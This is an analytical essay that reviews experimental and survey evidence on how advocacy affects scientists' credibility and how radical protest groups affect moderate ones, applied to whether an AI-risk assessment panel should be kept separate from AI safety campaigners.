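This 2017 experiment, often cited to reassure scientists who want to speak out, could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. If its six groups were equal in size, each had only about 200 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to speak without considering the repercussions.

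The nuclear result suggests that the damage to credibility depends on what a scientist proposes. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who gave only information with scientists who also proposed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the loss of credibility varies with the topic. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with opinion articles. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns were more credible than those who only gave information, but the advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation and mandatory measures. If AI follows the same pattern, a scientist would risk little credibility by asking for more public education about AI and more by asking governments to impose a pause.

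### Scientists who join protests

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in the rest he joined it.

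Trust in environmental scientists did not fall when the scientist joined the protest against drilling. The data were about 38 times more likely if his joining had no effect on that trust than if it had one. The evidence on trust in the scientist himself was much weaker, and if anything people trusted him slightly more when he joined. Republicans reacted no differently from Democrats. His presence also did not increase opposition to drilling, support for the activists or donations to environmental groups.

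Thürmer and colleagues got a different result. In their first experiment, 491 Americans each read two profiles of climate scientists. One scientist shared findings with the media as a neutral expert, and the other attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations) and slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists about equally.

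In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist who only taught and did research with one whom police had arrested for helping to block a railway line. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the credibility of the first scientist's findings at 8.15 and the activist's at 6.71, a medium-sized difference of 0.54 standard deviations. People were also slightly less inclined to act on climate change after reading about the activist. These effects were larger among people who trusted science less and smaller among people on the left.

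Thürmer and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who endorsed the protest only with one who joined it, not with one who stayed out. They have good evidence that this matters. They took their text about the arrest from an experiment by Friedman (2024), who found that civil disobedience did not make a scientist less credible than other kinds of public engagement did. Their participants rated the arrested scientist about as highly as Friedman's had, and the loss of credibility appeared only when they added a scientist who did not engage at all.

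This cannot be the whole explanation. Dablander and colleagues also asked all participants, including those whose story had no scientist in it, how much they trusted environmental scientists in general, and found no loss of trust there either. Another possible reason is that many readers hardly noticed the scientist. Only 29% of those whose story included him mentioned a scientist when they summarised it. Thürmer and colleagues' participants read full profiles of two scientists one after the other, which made the contrast hard to miss. A minister deciding whether to rely on a particular expert is probably in a situation more like theirs, because officials tend to ask who an adviser is and what he or she has done.

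### Taking a party's side

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected trust in an experiment with 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design. He then compared the 3,885 people who leaned towards either Biden or Donald Trump.

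Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* as much less well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and much less impartial (by 0.63). Biden supporters' trust barely rose. Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, and let them choose the sources. Infections were surging at the time, so the information had practical value. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design instead asked for *Nature*'s articles, and the endorsement reduced this by 14.2 percentage points, or more than a third. The endorsement had almost no effect on participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

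Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed a candidate. Zhang takes this as a sign that people were learning something about the journal, and were not just irritated by a reminder of politics. If so, a body with a reputation for neutrality could lose more trust by taking sides than one that everybody already considers partisan.

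Alabrese and colleagues studied individual scientists' political posts on Twitter, now X. They showed 1,704 Americans five invented academics, whose Twitter biographies and posts ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, and asked them to rate the academics' credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares the ratings with those for a politically neutral scientist.

| Scientist's posts | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
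|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | About the same | 26% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | About the same | 16% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 18% lower | 3% higher |
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 60% lower | 12% lower |

A repeat with 2,000 new respondents gave nearly the same results. The neutral scientist got the highest average rating, but mostly because each party's supporters rated the other side's scientists lower.

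In another task, Alabrese and colleagues found that economists who posted about politically charged research without declaring a party also lost credibility with people who disliked its implications. A panel that reports unwelcome findings may likewise lose some trust, even if it recommends nothing. An assessor who starts to campaign should therefore be compared with a neutral expert whom some people already distrust.

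Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, found that people across the political spectrum hold stereotypes about scientists' politics, for instance that scientists are liberal, and that these stereotypes affect how much people's own politics shape their trust in scientists. A scientist who says nothing about politics may therefore still not look neutral.

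### Giving advice without claiming proof

Scientists who give policy advice can lose less credibility by being honest about what their evidence can settle. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) ran three experiments in Germany, each with about 2,000 people, on school closures during the pandemic, domestic flights and the shooting of wolves. Participants read a short news item about a scientist who reported a finding and gave policy advice. An "epistocrat" claimed that the finding settled the matter and, in the school closures experiment, told politicians to "listen to the science". An "honest broker" used the same finding to support the same policy, but acknowledged that other considerations mattered and that society should discuss them.

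On average the broker gained little, at most about half a point on a seven-point scale. The gains came mostly from people who opposed the advice. In the disputes over flights and wolves, the broker's style raised opponents' trust in the scientist and the evidence by 0.48 to 0.76 standard deviations. It helped less in the schools dispute, perhaps because people had already heard a year of argument and settled their views. The one drawback was that people who wanted schools open had slightly less trust in the scientist who agreed with them when he was a broker.

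Post and Bienzeisler's experiments don't show that neutrality beats advocacy, because both the broker and the epistocrat recommended a policy. In Pielke's terms, their broker is an issue advocate, though a polite one. They also didn't measure whether the broker changed anybody's mind about the policy, and they acknowledge that the epistocrat may be more persuasive. Still, an AI scientist who wants a pause would probably antagonise opponents of a pause less by presenting it as one defensible response, with drawbacks that governments must weigh, than by claiming that science requires it.

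### What the public says it wants

Advocacy looks less risky for scientists' credibility in surveys than in most of the experiments. In 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues reported that majorities of German citizens, American citizens and climate scientists supported policy advocacy by climate researchers, though support was weaker among the public than among the scientists. Thürmer and colleagues report that in a 2025 study of 68 countries, also led by Cologna, 54% of people favoured advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

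In one American survey, 51% of people agreed that scientists should take an active part in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. In another, four in ten Americans expected scientists to concentrate on establishing sound facts.

The wording of these questions matters a great deal. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede et al., 2022) compared German surveys from before and during the pandemic. The share of Germans who thought political decisions should be based on science rose from 55.6% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020, but agreement that scientists should not get involved in politics rose too. The 2019 question concerned climate change and the later one the coronavirus, so some of the change may be due to the topic. Many people apparently want politicians to listen to scientists and scientists to keep out of politics, which is roughly the division of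 labour that separating assessment from advocacy would create.

Most of the experiments took place in the United States, where science is unusually partisan. In the 68-country study, Americans who trusted scientists more were much more likely to want them involved in public life, but in other countries this link was weaker or even reversed. Dablander and colleagues cite research across several countries that found no harm to the credibility of science from scientists' activism in any of them, and a benefit in some. American results may therefore exaggerate how much credibility advocacy would lose a body with a worldwide audience, although the US government is one of those that matter most to AI.

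### Why the losses vary so much

The experiments fit together fairly well if people treat advocacy as information about whose side a scientist is on. A climate scientist who calls for lower emissions reveals little, because most people expect it. A scientist who supports a disputed technology, is arrested or endorses a candidate reveals more, and people who dislike what they learn find the scientist less credible. This would also explain why declared brokers do better with opponents, since they show that they recognise the opponents' concerns. But this interpretation was made after the fact, and no experiment compared all these kinds of advocacy directly.

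An average can hide a loss of confidence within one group. Zhang's analysis covered 3,885 people, of whom 1,536 supported Trump and 2,349 supported Biden. After learning of the endorsement, Trump supporters' confidence that American scientists in general are well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations. Biden supporters' confidence rose by about 0.05, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The average change is (1,536 × −0.13 + 2,349 × 0.05) ÷ 3,885, or about −0.02, which is close to zero.

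For international agreements, sceptical governments can matter more than the average. Suppose a hypothetical treaty needs five governments to accept the evidence on AI risk, and each decides independently. Four have a 0.9 chance of accepting it, and the fifth, a sceptic, has a 0.5 chance. The average chance is 0.82, but the chance that all five accept is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.33. If campaigning by the assessors doesn't affect the first four but cuts the fifth's chance to 0.2, the average falls only to 0.76, while the chance that all five accept falls to about 0.13.

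Campaigning would still do more harm than good even if it impressed the four friendly governments. Raising each of them to 0.95 would bring the average back to 0.80, but the chance that all five accept would be only about 0.16. But campaigning helps if the four can go ahead without the fifth, because the fifth's distrust then does no harm and the chance that the four all accept rises from 0.66 to 0.81. So the harm from advocacy depends partly on whether an agreement can work without the governments that are hardest to convince. That is a question about AI and geopolitics, which experiments on trust can't settle.

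### From ratings to the trade

These results allow a rough check on the premise about credibility and pressure. Take the earlier made-up figures for separate bodies, a 0.6 chance of acceptance and a 0.3 chance of sufficient pressure, and suppose that a government's acceptance falls in proportion to the losses in the experiments. Ordinary activism cut perceived competence by about 4%, so the chance of sufficient pressure would only have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.31 to make up for it. The scientist's arrest cut credibility by 18%, which would require a chance of about 0.36. A loss like the 38% fall in Trump supporters' requests for *Nature*'s articles would require about 0.49.

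A rating on a scale doesn't measure how likely a government is to accept a report, so only the rough size of these numbers is meaningful. They suggest that mild advocacy damages credibility so little that even a modest gain in pressure would justify it, but that openly taking a side in front of a hostile audience damages it a lot. The premise is probably true only of the second kind of advocacy.

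The gains in these experiments were also small. The scientist in Dablander and colleagues' story won no extra support for the protesters' demands, and *Nature*'s endorsement hardly changed opinion. Friedman found that students worried more about climate change after reading about an activist scientist, and more still if police had arrested the scientist. But we can learn little from a single news story about the pressure a long campaign can put on a government.

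### Losses that spread to colleagues

Advocacy may reduce trust in assessors even when they work in separate institutions from the advocates. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists, who had endorsed nobody as a group. That drop was about 15% to 25% as large as the drop in their trust in *Nature*. Thürmer and colleagues found that the arrested scientist lowered trust in other scientists working on the same subject by 0.25 standard deviations, nearly half the loss in the credibility of that scientist's own findings.

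If AI works the same way, a prominent researcher who campaigns for a pause could make some governments trust the UN panel less, even if the researcher never worked for it. This slightly weakens the case for separation, which would limit the damage but not prevent it. However, neither Dave Wilson's posts nor the scientist's presence at the oil protest harmed colleagues' credibility. Spillover seems to be a risk mainly when the advocacy is conspicuous and divisive.

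### Ministers are not survey respondents

The main gap in this evidence is that nearly all the participants were members of the public, while the argument for separation is about governments and diplomats. None of these experiments tested officials or used an AI researcher as the scientist. They also didn't measure how advocacy affects a scientist's standing with other scientists, a worry that *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes from the loss of public trust.

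Alabrese and colleagues asked 135 journalists from several countries, the closest thing to a professional audience, to rate three of their invented scientists. Journalists earned a bonus if they chose an opinion piece that readers liked, which gave them some reason to choose carefully. They rated the strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than the neutral one and the strongly Democratic scientist only 5% less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But 62% of the journalists were liberals, and the conservatives rated the Democrat 18% to 28% lower, depending on the measure. The journalists' experience in judging sources evidently didn't prevent partisanship. The sample is small, especially for conservatives, and journalists aren't treaty negotiators, but the results are a reason to doubt that officials would simply ignore a scientist's politics.

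Advocacy could damage scientists' credibility less with officials than with the public. Officials have staff who can read the underlying research, and they often deal with the same experts for years. They may know that an expert favours a pause and still find the expert's technical judgement useful. None of the objections recorded in the UN vote on the panel's members concerned campaigning.

Advocacy could also do scientists more harm with governments than with the public. A member of the public who distrusts a scientist stops listening, but a government that already opposes regulation can use the scientist's advocacy as an excuse to reject the whole assessment, whether or not its officials privately believe the findings. A survey would miss this because it measures what people think, not what they find convenient to say. The career of Carl Sagan, the astronomer who both studied nuclear winter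 and campaigned on it, may therefore be more informative about governments than any of these experiments.

Public trust still matters to ministers indirectly, because elected governments can more easily act on evidence their voters believe. The direct effect of advocacy on scientists' credibility with governments could be tested fairly cheaply. Researchers could give civil servants from several countries the same summary of AI risks, tell only half of them that its lead author had publicly called for a pause in AI development, and ask whether they would pass the summary on to their minister.

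## How radical campaigners affect moderate groups

Keeping assessors and campaigners in separate institutions is only worthwhile if the campaigners help the assessors, or at least do them no harm. Sociologists have studied a similar relationship in protest movements, where radicals can affect groups that share their cause but ask for less or behave more politely. They call this the radical flank effect. The evidence, mostly from civil rights, animal rights and climate protests, suggests that radicals sometimes help moderates a little, mainly when the public can tell the two apart.

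### How radicals could help or hurt

Researchers have mostly studied how the contrast with radicals changes people's views of moderates. Someone who has just read about activists smashing windows may find a group that organises petitions more reasonable than before, although the group hasn't changed. Activists sometimes call this shifting the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

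Radicals could also strengthen the moderates' position in bargaining, because officials who want disruption to stop would rather negotiate with the politer group. This depends on whether a deal would reduce the disruption. Suppose a government rates the yearly burden of protests, including policing and embarrassment, at 10 and the yearly burden of the moderates' proposal at 4. The deal is worth making only if it would reduce the protests by more than 40%. Moderates who can't call off the radicals may struggle to promise such a reduction, especially if the radicals denounce the deal.

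Protests can also draw attention to an obscure issue, and moderate groups with detailed proposals can then use that attention. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, was unpopular and by its own account failed. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports research crediting it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Donors may also give more money to moderates because radicals alarm them or make them aware of a problem.

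Radical campaigners can also harm moderate groups when their bad reputation spreads to everyone who shares their cause. Opponents have a strong incentive to encourage this association. Governments may respond to radical tactics by restricting protest in general, including protest by moderates.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to the seven major American civil rights organisations up to 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). White donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as more radical Black organisations became active, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. Haines found no "white backlash" in the donations.

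Social Change Lab uses the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King, as its example of a radical organisation. Few people would call King a radical today, but the label depends on whom a group is compared with. Pause AI is radical compared with researchers who negotiate cheap safety measures with AI companies, but moderate compared with activists willing to break the law.

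Histories like this can't easily establish what caused what. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already winning the public's attention. A historian who looked only at the totals might then wrongly conclude that the radicals caused the moderates' success. A moderate group may also adopt more popular methods to distinguish itself from an unpopular radical one.

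According to Simpson and colleagues, a 2015 study by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found no evidence that armed groups fighting alongside mass nonviolent campaigns had an effect in either direction. Chenoweth and Schock complained that research on the subject tends to reflect "biases of case selection and context". People can choose a case that supports their view of radicals, such as the civil rights movement to defend them or a movement that collapsed to criticize them.

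### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments to get around this problem. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose goal and tactics varied. The group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all use of animal products. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

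The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate groups. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate group, according to what participants had read about the other group.

| The other group's behaviour | Animal rights (seven-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
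|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations on average in both experiments, below the conventional threshold for a small difference. In the animal rights experiment, the same tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

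Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the animal rights experiment, support was 0.22 points higher with the radical demand alone, but a difference that small could easily be chance with only about 280 readers per version, assuming the four versions had equal numbers. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say, because activists word their demands carefully and outsiders know this.

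Participants seem to have judged the moderate group by contrast. When the other group used radical tactics, participants rated the moderates' tactics as less radical and identified with the moderates more. Republicans and Democrats responded alike, and support for the wider causes, such as climate policy, didn't fall. But participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely than it would be for somebody who sees a protest on the news and hears from a moderate group months later. Simpson and colleagues admit this, and suggest that with a longer gap people might confuse the two groups instead.

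AI campaigners mostly combine a far-reaching demand with peaceful methods. Pause AI, for example, asks for a halt to a major industry's most important work but forbids its members to break the law. This combination is in the third row of the table, where the evidence that radicals help moderates is weakest. Officials may respond differently, since they read proposals in detail and might judge a demand for compulsory testing against a demand for a pause, but no experiment here tested them.

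Demands and tactics are also less distinct in practice than in the experiments. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, a related paper reporting three experiments, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. A warning that AI will kill everyone is a claim about the world, but people who find it unbelievable may hear it as inflammatory rhetoric.

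### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab tested the effect with a real protest. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity.

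The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew the most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Social Change Lab calls this a clear positive radical flank effect.

The protests probably explain only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil increased by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in scale points, the extra awareness accounts for about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in support. The COP27 climate summit, which overlapped with the protests, may account for some of the rest. Even the 0.02 is uncertain, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight may have become more aware of both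 groups without one affecting the other. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which Social Change Lab admits may have exaggerated the contrast.

Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, but not because of Just Stop Oil. People who had become more aware of the group were, if anything, slightly less supportive, though the difference could be chance. Awareness of Just Stop Oil seemed to go with lower support for climate policies among people who had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among people who already liked Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab considers this polarisation weak, but it still matters for AI because the argument for separating assessors from campaigners is about governments that are already reluctant.

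Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, examined the group's whole three-year campaign. They write that surveys around real events have given "very small" support to the radical flank effect. Just Stop Oil attracted far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but only 16% of the public viewed it favourably. In a survey of 250 people, only 17 could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

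After a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil, attention spread to the group's issue, oil and gas licences. Articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. But in the months when the group dominated the news, reporters wrote about the protesters rather than licences. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not shift opinion on climate change or licences in either direction.

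Conservative ministers also tried to link a moderate party to the radical campaigners. The Labour opposition wanted to ban new oil and gas licences, and Grant Shapps, then energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023, public opinion moved from favouring a ban to opposing one, mostly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments about energy security rather than to the protests, since hardly anybody knew what the protesters wanted. Opinion had returned to roughly where it started by February 2025, but the temporary loss of support would have mattered to a minister trying to pass a ban in July 2023.

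### Studies that found no gain, or a loss

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, two of the researchers behind the experiments on contrast, had already published the best-known evidence that extreme protest backfires. With Chloe Kovacheff, they ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People identified less with a cause when they saw its protests as harmful or highly disruptive, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The two sets of results are compatible, because a radical group can damage itself and discourage people from joining the cause while making a quieter group look better. Whether the movement benefits overall depends on how much it relies on each group.

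*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment that showed a representative sample of 8,001 people one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or none. The more extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. They did not benefit a moderate climate group. If the five experimental groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment would therefore probably have detected an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

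*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with different results. In the first, 485 people read a fictional newspaper story about students protesting against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the presence of a violent group increased support for a peaceful one. In the second, on an American anti-fracking movement, the radicals lost support but the moderates didn't gain any.

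In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the first of these experiments with 127 Americans. He found a gain for the moderates of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the original. His sample had fewer women and fewer conservatives than the original, and he published the replication himself, without journal review. Because the sample was so small, his estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.4. The original figure therefore looks too large, but a gain of 0.14, as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, would fit his data well.

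Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British people read about protests ranging from a peaceful rally to blockades and spray-painting. The researchers, including Nylund, concluded that disruptive protests can turn people against the activists, but found no evidence that they reduce support for the wider movement. This contradicts the French result, possibly because the protests or the countries differed.

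A 2025 review of this research by M. C. R. Chamberlain and O. J. Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderates. Many studies found that support rose, but violence by radicals made a fall more likely, and the backlash often spread to moderates. Moderates could benefit even if the public disliked the radicals, as long as people could understand the radicals' concerns and didn't think they had crossed a moral line.

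That line varies by country. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German press coverage of climate protests, thinks blocking roads may have crossed it in Germany, where he calls the car a "sacred cow". In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, activists who threw stones at people's cars still helped the moderates, but participants only read a paragraph about an invented group, which probably provokes less anger than sitting in a traffic jam.

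### Keeping a distance from the radicals

Moderates can avoid sharing the blame by openly criticising the radicals. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which a moderate climate group gained support from the presence of radicals only when it actively distanced itself from their actions, not when it endorsed them. Participants saw the group that distanced itself as less radical and identified with it more.

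The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without mentioning the radicals, so moderates may not always need to criticize radicals openly. But in those experiments, no opponents were trying to link the two groups. In real politics, if a moderate group stays silent, an opponent may describe the relationship for it, as Shapps did for Labour.

OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown in late 2025 after the authorities and the company's security staff warned of a threat that an activist had allegedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stop AI and Pause AI both responded with statements condemning violence in any form. Transformer published its account in the following days, when details were still emerging, so it is better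 evidence for the lockdown and the statements than for who made the threat.

Pause AI's statement was the kind of distancing that helped the moderates in Austria. Stop AI couldn't get the same benefit by condemning violence, because the public would ask about its own member. Other groups that work on AI safety fall between these two. They have no connection to the activist, but most people couldn't say how a policy institute that wants compulsory testing differs from a group that protests outside laboratories.

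The research most clearly predicts harm to moderates when campaigners make violent threats, and no organisation can prevent every supporter from making one. Transformer points out that a larger movement will have less control over what individuals do in its name. Some campaigners have looked for ways to attract attention without harming anyone else. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices after finding a short Pause AI protest too easy to ignore. A hunger strike disrupts much less than a blocked road, so it may attract attention with less risk of a backlash, though none of these experiments tested hunger strikes.

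### Leicht's case against an AI safety movement

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety is unlikely to benefit from a radical flank. He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates if the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct and can't link them. He thinks such separation is "very unlikely" when people already working on AI safety deliberately build the movement, for three related reasons.

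Few people outside a small expert audience know the field's internal divisions, so protests would be the first thing many people learned about AI safety. The field's determined opponents would use every mistake by the activists against everyone else in it. The same funders are likely to support both the activists and the policy organisations, which would give opponents documents linking the two. Leicht says little about shared staff, but notes that MATS, a successful training programme for careers in AI safety, had begun steering young people into movement-building.

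Leicht also worries about support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, which he attributes to widespread opposition that politicians believed was genuine. Politicians treat calls from voters as a sign of what many other voters think, but calls organised by a funded campaign are weaker evidence of this.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a senator thinks there is an even chance that voters are worried about AI. Without a campaign, a wave of calls has a 0.8 chance of happening if voters are worried and a 0.2 chance if they aren't, so after receiving one the senator should put the chance of real worry at 0.8. A campaign that can generate calls whether or not voters are worried might raise those chances to 0.9 and 0.6. Calls would then be more likely, but after receiving a wave of them the senator should put the chance of real worry at only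 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

The Senate vote is weak evidence for Leicht's argument because the harm he fears didn't happen. Pause AI also opposed the ban, and he says it didn't discredit the other opponents because it contributed very little compared with the populist right. The vote therefore shows what apparently spontaneous support can do, but gives no direct evidence that a visible AI safety movement would ruin that support. His other example, the harm that cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud did to AI safety's reputation, is better evidence of guilt by association. But Bankman-Fried was a major donor, not a radical activist, so the example supports Leicht's point about money more than his point about protest.

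Shared funding probably matters more to officials than to the public. Very few voters know who pays for a think tank, and the experiments show that the public judges groups mainly by what they do. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch AI safety funding closely and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major donors. Among these officials, a moderate organisation may already have the reputation that protests would give it, so a protest may do less additional harm than Leicht fears. He could reply that protests would still make it easier for officials to publicly defend dismissing the organisation's advice.

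His own advice also suggests a partial solution. He urges funders to dissociate themselves clearly from movement-building, and wants AI safety to rely on narrow organisations that represent particular groups, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on child sexual abuse material. If funders can keep their distance, funding the movement separately could better protect the moderates. The movement would probably be poorer and less professional, and might have less control over its most extreme members.

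Leicht also objects that a popular movement needs a simple, stable demand, while the most useful AI policies keep changing as the technology does. This problem would remain even if nobody confused the radicals with the moderates. He expects the movement to get stuck on outdated demands or drift towards more popular causes, such as job losses and hostility to technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the public with regulation that does little for safety. This would weaken the bargaining route, since moderates benefit from pressure only if it pushes governments in roughly the direction they want.

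Cathy Rogers, a co-author of a Social Change Lab report on AI and protest, told Transformer that policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. Joseph Miller, who leads Pause AI in Britain, points to the movement to abolish the slave trade, in which a small group that included former slaves, members of parliament and religious leaders lobbied lawmakers while building mass support. Close personal ties between its insiders and campaigners don't seem to have prevented success. But the abolition committee was founded in 1787 and the trade wasn't banned until 1807, and many people in AI safety think they have much less time.

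### Why an assessment body is not a moderate group

The research so far concerns groups that have roughly the same goals. The mandate of an assessment body such as the UN panel on AI doesn't allow it to campaign, so it isn't the moderate wing of a campaign.

The panel would benefit from contrast with the protesters only if people saw both as parts of the same movement and judged the panel to be the reasonable one. A government that sees them this way no longer regards the panel as neutral, so the panel would gain a reputation for moderation but lose its reputation for neutrality, which it needs. A government that sees the panel as separate won't compare the two, so the panel neither gains nor suffers.

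Simpson and colleagues suspect that flank effects may extend to neighbouring movements, because people don't distinguish clearly between them. This is a danger for a panel that works on the same subject as the campaigners. A sceptical minister who sees a report on AI risk and a march against AI companies in the same week may assume that the same people organised both.

The studies also measured only whether participants identified with a group, supported it or would sign its petition. An assessment panel needs governments to believe its findings, and people can find a group reasonable without trusting its figures. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on scientists who protest, in which a scientist's arrest slightly lowered trust in colleagues who studied the same subject instead of making them look better by comparison.

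A panel cannot easily distance itself from radicals as a moderate campaign group would. Friends of the Earth can say that a blockade goes too far or that a rival's demand is unrealistic. If the UN panel called a pause in AI development unrealistic, it would be taking a position on policy, which its mandate forbids. It could condemn violence, as almost anybody would, and repeat that it takes no side on a pause. The Austrian experiment suggests that distance helps, but the group in that experiment criticised the radicals' actions, which is much stronger than stating neutrality.

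Campaigners are most likely to help a panel by drawing attention to AI risk. A protest may lead journalists to look for a reliable account of that risk, and the panel can provide one without looking like a moderate protest group. This would help the panel most if coverage of the protest focused on the danger, but Just Stop Oil's experience suggests that it often focuses on the protesters.

Campaigners might also help a panel by pushing a government to offer a smaller concession. A government under pressure to halt AI development could instead commission a report, which is cheap and offends no company. The panel would gain money, members and official approval because of the protests, but the government would use its work as a reason to postpone a decision on halting development.

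## Evidence and pressure in climate policy

Governments have used a report to postpone a harder decision. When a senior UN official pressed for a climate treaty in the mid-1980s, the United States proposed assessing the science instead, and governments created the IPCC. They still signed a treaty in 1992. Since then, scientists have assessed climate change while others have campaigned about it. The table shows who did what in three episodes.

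| Episode | Evidence | Pressure | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins of the IPCC, 1985–1988 | Scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, and a small advisory group | Some of the same scientists, and the head of the UN Environment Programme | Set up the IPCC under their own control |
| The 1.5°C limit, 2009–2019 | The IPCC and Britain's Climate Change Committee | Small island states, school strikers and Extinction Rebellion | Put the limit in the Paris Agreement; Britain legislated for net zero |
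| The world court's opinion, 2019–2025 | The IPCC | Law students from the Pacific, then Vanuatu | Asked the court what international law requires of them |

### Scientists who asked for cuts

In October 1985 an international group of scientists met at Villach at the invitation of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They predicted that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world would warm more than ever before in human history, and urged scientists and policymakers to start exploring policies together.

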